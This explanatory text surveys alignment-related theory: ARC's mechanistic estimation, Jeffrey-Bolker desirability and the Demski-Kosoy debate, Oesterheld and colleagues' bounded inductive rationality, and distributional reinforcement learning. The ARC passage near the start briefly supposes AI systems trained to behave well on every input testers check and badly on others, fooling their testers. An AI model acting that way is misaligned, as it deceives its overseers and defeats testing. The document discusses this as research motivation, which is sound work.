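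ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but informally, a mechanistic estimator must not assume that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. Suppose there is a simple reason to expect a circuit with n input bits to output 0 on average, but the estimator checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, unless someone explains why the circuit keeps returning 1. ARC wants this, even though it looks perverse as statistics, because it worries about AI systems that might behave well on every input a tester would think of and badly on others.

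The argument for the principle is that large surprises have explanations. For example, suppose a simple argument puts the average output of a circuit with 100 input bits at 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 inputs. But perhaps only ten of the bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1. Given an explanation that identifies those ten bits, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations.

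David Matolcsi, who used to work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has objected that some of what a network learns has no deeper explanation. For instance, a language model learns that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and nobody could derive this from the network's structure. Mike Winer gives a partial reply in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). He agrees that nobody can deduce how often people ask for help with homework, and thinks it is fine to learn such facts about the world from samples. He argues that training may shape a network to fool its testers, but nothing has shaped nature to do so. His reply leaves open how an algorithm should separate the brute facts stored in a network from the behaviour the algorithm ought to explain.

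Even if an explanation of a network exists, it might be impossible to find by inspecting the weights. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its outputs, and a network's weights might hide a computation in the same way. ARC therefore wants to build the explanation during training, as each piece of structure appears.

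ARC also conjectured a stronger version of the principle, that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite "cumulative squared error", the sum of its squared errors over all N. For sampling this sum is infinite, because the squared error after N samples is proportional to 1/N and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Keeping it finite amounts to a logarithmic speedup. In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported estimators that achieve this for three kinds of problem, including random formulas like those above, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. They also reported that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to the general conjecture. The counterexample does not refute the original principle, which requires only that an estimator match sampling.

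The results so far provide little evidence about trained networks. Cumulant propagation works on random weights because departures from normality are small and the lowest orders capture most of them. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would need instructions on which ones to track. Winer admits that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding and using such structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". The models ARC has studied most closely are tiny. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the largest one ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and that substantial work on one with 432 did not lead to a full understanding.

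## Can an agent have preferences without a utility function over complete worlds?

To choose between actions, an agent needs to estimate how good the outcomes would be as well as how likely they are. In the usual account, a *utility function* gives every world a number that measures how much the agent values it, and the value of an event is the probability-weighted average utility of the worlds in which the event happens. Taken literally, this requires the agent to put a value on complete descriptions of everything. In the 1960s Richard Jeffrey, who also devised the updating rule for uncertain evidence, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed an alternative in which the agent values events directly, without complete worlds.

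### Values that average

The Jeffrey-Bolker agent assigns a probability P(A) and a desirability V(A) to every proposition A that it considers possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that Jeffrey read V(A) as *news value*, meaning how pleased or disappointed the agent would be to learn that A is true. Actions, such as "I take my umbrella", are propositions too, and the agent picks the available action with the highest desirability.

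If A and B cannot both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, uses the example of a refreshing swim with friends, which might end in cramp. Suppose the agent gives a swim without cramp a probability of 0.19 and a value of 10, and a swim with cramp a probability of 0.01 and a value of −20. The swim is then worth

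(0.19 × 10 − 0.01 × 20) / 0.20 = 8.5.

The −20 can itself be an average. The agent might think that a swimmer with cramp has a 2% chance of drowning, and value drowning at −1,000 and surviving at 0. The value of the swim then depends on the agent's beliefs about cramp, and the value of cramp depends on its beliefs about drowning.

In *A note on the scaling of desirability*, Schwarz suggests separating desires from beliefs by looking at the desirability of maximally specific propositions, which are in effect complete worlds. Bolker's version of the theory has no such propositions. The agent can always divide a proposition further, even if only by how an extra coin would land, so every value is an average of more detailed values.

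This theory takes expectations as basic only for value. V(A) is the agent's direct estimate of how good things are if A is true, and the agent doesn't compute it from the utilities of worlds. But the averaging rule also needs probabilities, so probabilities are as basic as desirabilities.

### From a ranking to two numbers

Bolker started from a ranking of propositions and proved that suitable probabilities and desirabilities exist if the ranking meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out:

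- **Ordering.** The agent can compare any two propositions, and its preferences are transitive.
- **Averaging.** If A and B are incompatible and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If A and B are equally good, "A or B" is just as good.
- **Impartiality.** A certain test for whether two propositions are equally probable always gives the same answer.
- **Continuity.** If a sequence of ever broader propositions approaches a limit, their places in the ranking approach the limit's place.

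The propositions must also form a *complete atomless Boolean algebra*. This means the agent can negate any proposition, join any number of them with "or", even infinitely many, and divide any possible proposition into two more specific ones.

The impartiality condition includes a test for whether an agent considers two propositions equally probable. The test takes two incompatible propositions A and B that are equally good, and a better proposition C that is incompatible with both. The less probable A is, the better "A or C" is, because C has more weight in the average. If the agent is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", it must consider A and B equally probable. The condition requires the same result when C is replaced with any other proposition that is not exactly as good as A and B. Broome objects that this explanation of the test relies on the averaging formula, which the axioms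 are supposed to establish. Jeffrey's own defence of the condition was "The axiom is there because we need it".

Savage's theory demands more of the agent than Jeffrey's, because the agent must rank even acts that make no sense. If one outcome is "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather", the agent must rank an act that produces this outcome when the weather is cold. Jeffrey's agent ranks only propositions that it thinks could be true.

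### The same preferences with different beliefs

Because Jeffrey's theory asks for fewer preferences, it reveals less about the agent's beliefs. Demski, in *Probability is real and value is complex*, gives the example of a traveller who can go left or right. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a fairly nice village and the left path to a swamp. Suppose the traveller considers all four combinations equally likely. The last two columns of this table describe exactly the same preferences as the first two:

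| | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, go left | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Left World, go right | 0.25 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
| Right World, go left | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.3125 | −0.4 |
| Right World, go right | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.67 |

The new numbers are P′ = P × (1 − V/2) and V′ = V/(1 − V/2). P′V′ equals PV, so values still average correctly, and V′ rises whenever V does, so the ranking of propositions is unchanged. Going left has a value of 0.25 in the original description and 0.29 in the new one, and in both it beats going right. In the original description, the choice of path is independent of which world the traveller is in, but under P′, Right World is 71% likely if the traveller goes left. The traveller's preferences fit both descriptions, so they can't be used to tell which is correct.

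The hyperinflation bet was ambiguous in the same way, since a low price could reflect either a low probability or a nearly worthless dollar.

If a certainly true proposition has value 0, multiplying each proposition's probability by 1 + cV, where V is its value, and dividing its value by the same factor leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. This works for any number c that keeps the factor positive for every proposition. If V has neither an upper nor a lower limit, only c = 0 works, so the probabilities are unique. Broome finds it unclear what is special about preferences of this kind. The philosopher James Joyce restores uniqueness by also giving the agent a ranking of propositions by likelihood. He sees no flaw in the original result, because he thinks reasonable conditions on someone's preferences should not be enough to settle their beliefs. Economists usually want to infer beliefs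 from choices, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may be one of the main reasons they have largely ignored the theory.

### Good news and good choices

A more serious objection is that good news and good choices can differ. Broome describes a game between you and a twin who thinks much as you do. Each of you acts nice or nasty. If you both act nice you get 5 each, and if you both act nasty you get 1 each. If only one of you acts nasty, that person gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Suppose you are 90% sure that your twin will do whatever you do. Then

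V(nice) = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5 and V(nasty) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6.

By the theory, you should therefore act nice. But your choice does not affect your twin's, and you do better by acting nasty whatever your twin does. Most people conclude that a self-interested player should act nasty.

Broome accepts that this may be a good objection to using desirability to make decisions, but he defends desirability as a measure of value. You would be right to be pleased if you learned that you were going to act nice, since your twin would probably do the same. On this reading, V describes what the agent has reason to hope for, and the agent needs a further theory to decide what to do.

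### Demski's button

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) uses the Jeffrey-Bolker theory to argue against a view called *reductive utility*. In this view, a world is more or less a complete physical configuration of the universe, utility is a function of worlds, and a computer could calculate any world's utility as accurately as one likes.

Demski objects that an agent with a utility function over complete worlds has to find everything it cares about in a description of particles. If it cares about beauty, for example, its utility function must contain a beauty detector. The Jeffrey-Bolker agent can instead have beliefs and desires about anything it can think about, including tables and chairs as directly as quarks.

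Demski also objects that requiring utility functions to be computable rules out some simple preferences. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. One can write each world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day of the press and 0 for every other day. A program that calculates utility must eventually return something close to −10 for the string of all zeros, after reading only finitely many digits, say the first thousand. It must therefore return the same answer for a world in which the agent presses the button on day 1,001, where the correct answer is 10. So no program can calculate this utility function.

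The agent can still calculate how good its prospects are. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1/4 to never pressing the button and (3/4) × 2⁻ᵗ to pressing it on day t. Its initial estimate is 10 × 3/4 − 10 × 1/4 = 5. If it does not press on the first day, the original probabilities of pressing on a later day add up to 3/8, compared with 1/4 for never pressing. The probability of never pressing therefore rises to 2/5, and the estimate falls to 2.

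| Days without a press | Probability of never pressing | Estimated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 5 |
| 1 | 2/5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4/7 | −1.4 |
| 3 | 8/11 | −4.5 |

These estimates obey the averaging rule. At the start, the agent has a 3/8 chance of pressing on the first day, which is worth 10, and a 5/8 chance of not pressing that day, which is worth 2, for an average of 5. The agent will in fact press the button immediately, because 10 is more than 2.

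The example is a good argument against requiring utility functions to be computable, but not against utility functions themselves, because this agent has a clear one, which assigns 10 to every string that contains a 1 and −10 to the string that doesn't. Demski later acknowledged having set up "a false dichotomy for illustration" and split the case into three claims: agents can have beliefs about events without worlds, they can value events without worlds, and uncomputable utility functions seem less strange if the agent only uses expectations.

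Describing worlds differently could make the utility function computable, but Demski objects that some strings would then describe no world. If the first digit recorded whether the agent ever presses the button, a program could read off the utility at once. But a string with 1 as its first digit and zeros forever after would record a press that never happens, and no program could discover this by reading finitely many digits.

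### Kosoy's objections

In a critical review of Demski's post, Vanessa Kosoy, one of the developers of infra-Bayesianism, agrees that an agent should not have to state its preferences in terms of particles, because its understanding of physics may change. But Kosoy thinks the Jeffrey-Bolker theory only hints at a solution. It doesn't specify the language of the propositions or how the agent should revise its desirabilities after an observation, and nobody has proved that the resulting agent would behave well.

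This complaint is easy to answer when the agent learns that D is true and already had an opinion about "A and D". It can then use V(A and D) as its new value for A, as the agent with the button did. But this doesn't help an agent that learns about something it previously had no concept of, such as quarks, which is the case that most concerns Kosoy.

Kosoy also doubts that uncomputable utilities often have computable expectations. In the button example, the agent can calculate its estimates because someone wrote the 1/4 into its beliefs. Suppose instead that a series of coin tosses chooses a random computer program at the start, and that the agent presses the button on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. The agent can calculate the chance of a press on any given day by running the possible programs for that many steps. But the chance that it *ever* presses the button is the chance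 that a random program halts. This number, Chaitin's constant, is uncomputable, so the agent cannot calculate its expected utility even at the start. Running more programs for longer gives it better lower bounds, but it can never tell how far they are from the answer.

In a reply to another commenter on the post, Demski would not require countable additivity, because an agent can't check it by looking at finitely many of its beliefs. Without that requirement, the agent in this example could treat "I will press the button eventually" as a separate proposition with its own probability. If the daily chances add up to 0.6, for instance, it could give this proposition a probability of 0.99, and all its later estimates would be computable.

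Strangely, though, the agent remains at least 97.5% sure that it will still press the button, and values its prospects at 9.5 or more, however long it waits. With countable additivity, that value would fall towards −10. Bolker's theorem also rules out such beliefs unless the agent regards "I will press the button, but on no numbered day" as a genuine possibility, because the theorem's continuity condition requires countable additivity.

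Kosoy also objects that preferences like these may leave the agent with no best plan. Suppose pressing the button on day t is worth 10 − 1/t. Waiting one more day is always slightly better than pressing now, but an agent that always waits ends up with −10. Demski would accept only a limit on how much the agent can lose, as in logical induction, where the agent's prices only have to be hard to exploit. In Demski's preferred theory, utility is a logically uncertain variable with such a price. Demski admits that this agent might put off pressing the button forever while believing each day that it will stop procrastinating, and regards this as an alignment problem if people build a system that does it.

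Demski wants a theory this general so that it doesn't exclude preferences people may really have. Kosoy would rather understand the computable case thoroughly before generalising, and finds utility functions like the one for the button poorly motivated. The button alone is weak evidence that people have uncomputable preferences, since someone who cares about pressing it can press it. A wish that humanity should never die out is a better example, because no finite stretch of history could show that it had come true.

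### Keeping the utility function

Kosoy instead proposes defining utility over whatever concepts the agent starts with, such as people, and letting the agent learn physics as a more detailed model of how these things behave. Demski doubts that human values fit any one set of concepts. Someone might think about a problem partly as an economist and partly as a hippie, and may never finish reconciling the two views. Kosoy replies that people's preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, so an AI should learn how they change instead of expecting a theory of rationality to explain it.

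Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* develops a formal theory that keeps utility functions. Each hypothesis in this theory covers both computations and physical states, and different hypotheses can describe the physical states in different terms. An operation called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the universe runs. The agent's utility function can depend on these computations, so it doesn't need rewriting when the agent adopts a new physics. However, the agent must replace ordinary expectations with infra-Bayesian, worst-case ones.

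This approach includes a *monotonicity principle*, which is roughly that running an additional computation can never make things worse. That appears to conflict with human preferences, since most people would rather some experiences, such as torture, never happened. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy calls this the strongest objection to the theory and says that every known solution "requires biting a strange philosophical bullet".

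### Learning what one values

Later work supplies part of what Kosoy found missing. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends the Jeffrey-Bolker theory to agents that have not yet thought through everything they care about. Such an agent starts with a coarse set of propositions. When it reflects on an action, it divides the action into more specific versions and gives each a probability and a value.

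London and Mohseni require the agent's present value for an action to equal the value it expects to give that action after reflection. Goldstein and others place the same condition on an agent's later estimates. Suppose an agent values "take the job" at 5 and has no better option. It expects to discover on reflection that there are two equally likely ways of taking the job, one worth 3 more than the other, but it doesn't yet know which is better. After reflection, taking the job will still be worth 5 overall, as the condition requires, but the two ways of taking it will be worth 6.5 and 3.5, and the agent will be able to choose the better one.

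London and Mohseni prove that reflecting on one's best option has positive expected value whenever the agent is uncertain about what it will find. This is because the best part of a bundle is worth more than the average of its parts, unless all the parts are equally good.

They also apply the idea to conflicts. An arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange, and at first each thinks that sharing it is no better than fighting over it. On reflection, the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. Once the two distinguish between ways of sharing the orange, both prefer one of those ways to a fight.

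The theorem assumes that reflection takes no time or effort and that the agent can choose between the versions it discovers. Someone who finds that a job could turn out well or badly, but has no control over which, gains nothing from the distinction unless it changes how the job compares with other options. The theory describes the agent's expectations about its own reflection but gives no method for reflecting. It assumes that all the finer propositions already exist in a complete atomless algebra before the agent considers them, so it leaves open Kosoy's question about what language they are in.

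## Can an agent choose well from estimated rewards alone?

The Jeffrey-Bolker agent doesn't need complete worlds, but it needs a probability for every proposition it values. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that needs much less and faces a sequence of decisions. For each decision, the agent picks an option and states a single number, the reward it expects from that option. It needs no probabilities, and it doesn't have to estimate the rewards of the options it rejects.

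"A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" is about agents that can't work out everything that follows from what they know. Suppose an agent can choose either 0.6 units of reward or a reward equal to the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under standard Bayesian decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit and choose it if it is 1. That calculation is probably infeasible, and the sensible choice seems to be the 0.6.

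### Estimates and promises

A *decision problem* is a finite list of options. In round t, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward as eₜ, and receives a reward rₜ. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1. The agent never sees what rewards the other options would have given, and the theory doesn't assume that there is a fact about what they would have been. The agent aims only for a high reward in the current round.

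A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it, like a chess adviser who says that a certain move is worth 0.6 points on average. The agent considers a whole class of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. It has to meet two requirements:

- **No overestimation.** As the number of rounds grows, any average excess of the estimates over the rewards must shrink to nothing.
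- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. Across the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis, its *record* must fall without limit. The record is the total reward from the tests minus the total that the hypothesis promised for them.

Either requirement alone does little to constrain the agent. It could avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, whatever it chose, and if it always estimated 1, no promise would be high enough to need testing. Under both requirements, its estimates must be at least as high as every promise it cannot discredit, and it must then earn at least as much as it estimates.

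Without promises, an agent that follows whichever hypothesis has earned the most can be misled. Suppose poor rounds offer a choice of 0.2 or 0.4, and rich rounds a choice of 0.6 or 0.9. One hypothesis always takes the larger number. Another takes 0.4 in poor rounds but only 0.6 in rich ones. If the agent happens to test the first only in poor rounds and the second only in rich rounds, their average rewards are 0.4 and 0.6, so the worse hypothesis looks better. Promises fix this because the first hypothesis can promise 0.4 in poor rounds and 0.9 in rich ones. The reward matches the promise whenever the agent tests it, so the agent can't go on estimating less than 0.9 in rich rounds. Choosing the test rounds at random would also remove the bias, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't want rationality to depend on random numbers that the environment can't predict.

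### A bet on digits of π

Suppose that in round t the agent can either bet on the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π or take a sure payment, which is 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.6 in even rounds. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. By round 100, the digit's position is a 31-digit number. Assume that half of the digits offered as bets are 1s and that no program within the agent's limits can guess them better than chance.

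One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Its record stays at 0, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. So after some round, the agent's estimate is at least 0.4 in every odd round and at least 0.6 in every even round.

A second hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. The bet pays 0.5 on average, so each test raises this hypothesis's record by an average of 0.01. The record cannot fall without limit, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 in every round. The same argument works for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

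The agent's long-run estimates are therefore at least 0.5 in odd rounds and 0.6 in even ones, so they average at least 0.55. Since the agent isn't allowed to overestimate, it has to earn at least 0.55 on average. It can do this only by taking the bet in nearly all odd rounds and the sure payment in nearly all even ones. It can't earn more than 0.55 without predicting the digits, so its estimates can't average more than that in the long run. Following either hypothesis all the time would earn only 0.5.

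### Running an auction

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has some wealth in a virtual currency and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts the bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

In the π example, let three hypotheses start with 10 units each:

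| Hypothesis | Recommends | Promises | Average gain per win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Sure payment | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0 |
| Cautious | Bet | 0.49 | +0.01 |
| Boastful | Bet | 0.9 | −0.4 |

The boastful hypothesis wins every auction at first and runs out of money after about 25 rounds. The cautious hypothesis then usually wins the odd rounds, giving the agent an estimate of 0.49, and the safe one usually wins the even rounds, giving an estimate of 0.6. A new hypothesis that promised 0.499 would outbid the cautious one, and further competition would push the estimate in odd rounds towards 0.5.

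Bad luck can ruin a good hypothesis too. The cautious one makes so little per win that it has roughly a 45% chance of going broke at some point. The auction therefore also pays every hypothesis an allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) in round n to the i-th hypothesis on the list. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, every hypothesis eventually gets another chance, but these chances become rare. If the boastful hypothesis is third on the list and has nothing left at round 25, it cannot outbid the cautious one again until about round 2,000. If it then immediately loses everything, its next chance comes at about round 170,000.

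This procedure meets both requirements. No hypothesis can bid more than its wealth, so the winners' total losses cannot exceed the total allowance plus any starting wealth. With this formula, the allowance totals less than 24 units over the first million rounds, so it lets the agent overestimate by at most 0.000024 per round on average. For coverage, a hypothesis that promises more than the agent's estimate must have too little wealth to back its promise. Its allowance grows without limit, so its losses must have too.

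The auction takes only slightly more computation than running the hypotheses, but the agent can't be quite as fast as they are. If it were, one hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1 for it. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it.

### What the agent is sure to earn

If an efficient program can identify an option in each round and calculate a minimum reward for it, then any agent that meets the two requirements, whether or not it uses an auction, will in the long run earn an average reward at least as high as the average of those minimums. Nobody can therefore keep extracting money from such an agent if it has an easy way to decline.

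This holds even when the environment contains a copy of the agent's program. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program would choose the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options would contradict itself. If it knew it was going to choose the first, it would also know that the second was worth 1, and would choose that instead. The agent in this theory gets 0 whenever it takes the second option, so it learns to take the first.

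Similar theorems cover lotteries. If one option in each round is an independent random draw whose mean an efficient program can calculate, the agent almost surely earns at least the average of those means. The result extends to nonrandom sequences, such as the digits of π, as long as no method within the agent's computational limits can pick out rounds whose average reward differs from the stated mean. In effect, the agent learns to value a lottery at its expected reward without having a distribution over its outcomes. However, some hypothesis has to calculate the mean, and its program may well use a distribution.

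A more contentious case is a version of *Newcomb's problem*, in which the rewards depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. The agent chooses the first option with probability p. The first option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more. An agent that doesn't randomise earns 0.75 if it takes the first option and 0.25 if it takes the second, so it learns to take the first.

The second option is better by the usual standard for learners of this type, *regret minimisation*, which compares the agent's reward with what the other option would have paid on the same prediction. An agent that always takes the first option earns 0.75 when the second would have paid 1, so its regret is 0.25 per round. An agent that always takes the second earns only 0.25 but has no regret. In 2021 Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved that reinforcement learners that choose by estimated values cannot settle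 on a policy unless its actions are the best ones given that policy, which rules out always taking the first option here. Oesterheld and colleagues consider it perverse to require an agent to minimise its own reward. But anyone who thinks you should defect against a twin who thinks as you do in the Prisoner's Dilemma will probably prefer the second option here too. The agent's preference for the first option also depends on whether the predictor foresees the rounds in which the agent tests the second.

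### Games between two such agents

When two of these agents play a game repeatedly, each averages at least as much as it could guarantee itself with a single fixed choice. In the game with the twin, acting nasty guarantees 1. (Dividing the payoffs by 7 would fit them into the range from 0 to 1.) The *folk theorem* of Oesterheld and colleagues is that, for any pattern of play that gives both players more than this minimum, some pair of such agents comes arbitrarily close to it in the long run. So two agents can both act nice almost all the time and get close to 5 each, even though each cares only about the current round.

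The theorem also permits much worse patterns. One agent can act nasty three times out of four while the other always acts nice, so the first averages 6.5 and the second 1.25. The two requirements do not favour the fairer outcome.

In the proof, the agents follow the chosen pattern in most rounds. In the rare other rounds, one agent tests any hypothesis that promises more than its estimate, while the other makes the choice that most lowers the tested hypothesis's reward. When both agents normally act nice, the hypothesis "act nasty and get 7" would keep its promise in an ordinary round, but the agent tests it only when the other agent is also nasty, so it gets 1 and fails. The two requirements restrict how a hypothesis must perform in its tests, but not when the agent tests it. Promises remove this kind of bias only if the hypothesis can predict which rounds will be bad for it.

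In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld was unsure whether cooperation would arise without special arrangements. Two exact copies always make the same choice, so each finds that cooperating brings a reward of 5 and defecting a reward of 1, and both learn to cooperate. But if a hypothesis can make an agent's choice depend on something the other agent doesn't share, such as a private random number, the agent can sometimes defect while the other cooperates. In Oesterheld's experiments with fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect.

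### The cost of finding out

The agent has to see its rewards, which is a real restriction in the π example. By round 100, someone has to compute a digit that the agent cannot, or the bet never pays. De Finetti accepted a similar limit when he assigned probabilities only to events that someone could verify.

The agent also can't learn whether advice is good without following it. A logical inductor, by contrast, can set its prices by simulating a market of trading programs. A new trader can start with a tiny stake that hardly moves the prices, and it gains influence if its predictions turn out well. The alternative is to let a logical inductor predict the reward of each option and take the best. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows how this can fail when an agent chooses between rewards of 5 and 10. The agent may keep taking the 5 because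 it wrongly expects less from the 10, and since it never takes the 10, nothing corrects the mistake.

The auction avoids this trap because it never stops trying hypotheses that have done badly. As Oesterheld told Filan, an agent with a disastrous hypothesis on its list will occasionally make the disastrous decision. This is tolerable if the worst outcome is a reward of 0 and another round follows, but not if the mistake prevents any further rounds.

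The guarantees also cover only long-run averages, so an agent that makes absurd choices for the first billion rounds can still meet both requirements. How fast an agent learns depends on how soon a good hypothesis receives money and on how much the bad ones receive.

### Plans that take several steps

An agent that cares only about the current round will take a high reward now even if it means low rewards for the next thousand rounds. Each hypothesis could instead promise the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. Oesterheld thinks this would probably work, but when a hypothesis has a good long-term plan, its promise would have to account for other hypotheses outbidding it before the plan is finished.

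*The Hyena problem in long-term planning* describes a problem that can arise when hypotheses buy the right to a later reward. Suppose an action on day 1 leads to a coin toss on day 2 and a reward on day 3, which is 15 after heads and 5 after tails. The reward averages 10, so a hypothesis should be willing to pay up to 10 for it. But if owners must sell to anyone who offers more than they paid, a rival can wait for the toss and outbid an owner who paid 10 only if the coin lands heads. The first owner then gets about 10 after heads and 5 after tails, an average of 7.5, so it will bid no more than that on day 1. The agent would then choose an alternative worth 8 over an action worth 10. If owners may refuse to sell, a hypothesis that starts out rich can hold on to long plans and keep better hypotheses out.

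One remedy is to let the owner's price depend on the toss, so that the rival would have to pay 15 after heads. The owner then has to track the values 15 and 5 and how the coin landed, whereas before it needed only the average of 10.

### Questions the estimates leave open

After many rounds of the π example, the agent that estimates only rewards values the bet at about 0.5. Suppose someone offers a ticket that pays 1 only when two unrelated digits are both 1. An agent that gives each digit a probability of 1/2 of being 1, and treats the digits as independent, can immediately value the ticket at 0.25. The first agent's estimates of 0.5 for the single bets don't commit it to any value for the ticket. It needs a hypothesis that promises about 0.25 for such tickets, and enough rounds to confirm that they pay about that much on average.

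We can infer something like a probability from the agent's choices. If it is repeatedly offered a choice between the bet and various sure payments, in the long run it will nearly always take the bet when the payment is below 0.5 and refuse it when the payment is above. But this works only for questions that recur, and the agent never fully settles on an answer. If it had to name the most it would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, it would name one price in nearly all rounds, but Oesterheld notes that it would also name every other price infinitely often, including the full $1.

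The two requirements also do not guarantee that the agent's estimates for related bets are consistent with one another in the way coherent prices must be. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their criterion could ensure this, as logical induction does in the limit.

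## When does an AI system need a distribution and not only an average?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards how to act over many steps. Researchers have built some agents that learn only the mean of their future reward and others that learn its whole distribution, so they can compare the two kinds by experiment.

At each step the agent is in a *state*, such as a position in a game. It takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its *return* G is the sum of its future rewards, each multiplied by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps until that reward. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards usually count for less. The *value function* V gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows a fixed *policy*, or rule for choosing actions.

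The return from a state is the next reward R plus γ times the return from the next state S′. Expectations add, so

V(s) = E[R + γV(S′)].

This is the *Bellman equation*. The agent can use it to learn before a game ends, by moving its estimate of V(s) slightly towards R + γV(S′) after each step. Apart from the reward and the discount, the equation is the rule that today's expectation should equal the expected value of tomorrow's expectation. To choose actions, the agent keeps a value for each action in each state and picks the action with the highest value.

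Suppose the agent moves from a starting state to state A with probability 0.6 and to state B with probability 0.4, with no reward for the move and no discounting. If A is worth 0 and B is worth 10, the starting state is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.

### Learning the whole distribution

In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) argued that agents should learn the distribution of the return. In the distributional version of the Bellman equation, the return from a state has the same distribution as R + γG′, where G′ is the return from the next state.

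The C51 program stores a probability for each of 51 evenly spaced returns from −10 to 10. To update the probabilities for a state, it takes the 51 returns for the next state, multiplies them by γ and adds the reward. The results usually fall between the stored values, so C51 splits the probability of each one between its two neighbours. For example, if a result is 4.1, C51 moves 75% of its probability to 4.0 and 25% to 4.4, which keeps the mean at 4.1.

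Across 57 Atari games, C51's mean score was 701% of a human player's, while DQN, a similar network that learned only means, scored 228%. The median scores were 178% and 79%. The difference was puzzling because, when playing, C51 used its distribution only to pick the action with the highest mean. Bellemare and colleagues pointed to a moment in *Space Invaders* when firing too early loses the game. C51's distribution represented losing and surviving as separate outcomes, whereas an average blends them into a return that never occurs. They suggested that keeping the outcomes separate makes learning more stable, but they had not isolated the cause of the higher scores.

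### Which summaries can an agent update?

A return can take so many values that an agent has to summarise its distribution with a limited list of numbers. Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, call a list *Bellman closed* if the agent can always calculate a state's list from the rewards and the next states' lists. A list containing only the mean is Bellman closed because the Bellman equation gives this calculation.

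The first two moments together are also closed. Let M₁(S′) and M₂(S′) be the expected return and the expected squared return from the next state. Squaring R + γG′ and taking expectations gives

E[G²] = E[R² + 2γR M₁(S′) + γ² M₂(S′)].

The median is not closed. In both rows of this table, B is worth exactly 10 and A has a median of 0:

| Return from A | First two moments at A | First two moments at the start | Median at the start |
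|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for certain | 0 and 0 | 4 and 40 | 0 |
| 0 with probability 0.6, 20 with probability 0.4 | 8 and 160 | 8.8 and 136 | 10 |

In the second row, the agent ends up with 0, 10 or 20 with probabilities 0.36, 0.40 and 0.24, so the median is 10. No formula that uses only the medians of A and B can give 0 in one case and 10 in the other. The moments at the start, by contrast, are weighted averages of the moments at A and B. The variance at the start depends on the means at A and B as well as their variances. In the first row, the returns from A and B both have variance 0, but the return from the start has variance 24 because the means differ.

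The probability of a single event is no easier to update than a median. To find the chance that the return is at least 10 when the next reward is 3, the agent needs the chance that the return from the next state is at least 7/γ. Each step therefore requires the probability for a new threshold.

Rowland and colleagues consider finite lists of expectations E[h(G)], where each h is a function of the return G. They prove that if such a list is closed, then the list plus the constant 1 carries exactly the same information as the first L moments, for some L. A reward of r turns h(x) into h(x + r), which must be a weighted sum of functions already on the list. Powers meet this condition, since (x + r)² = x² + 2rx + r². Exponentials do too, but discounting turns eˣ into e^(γx), then e^(γ²x), and so on, and a finite list cannot contain them all.

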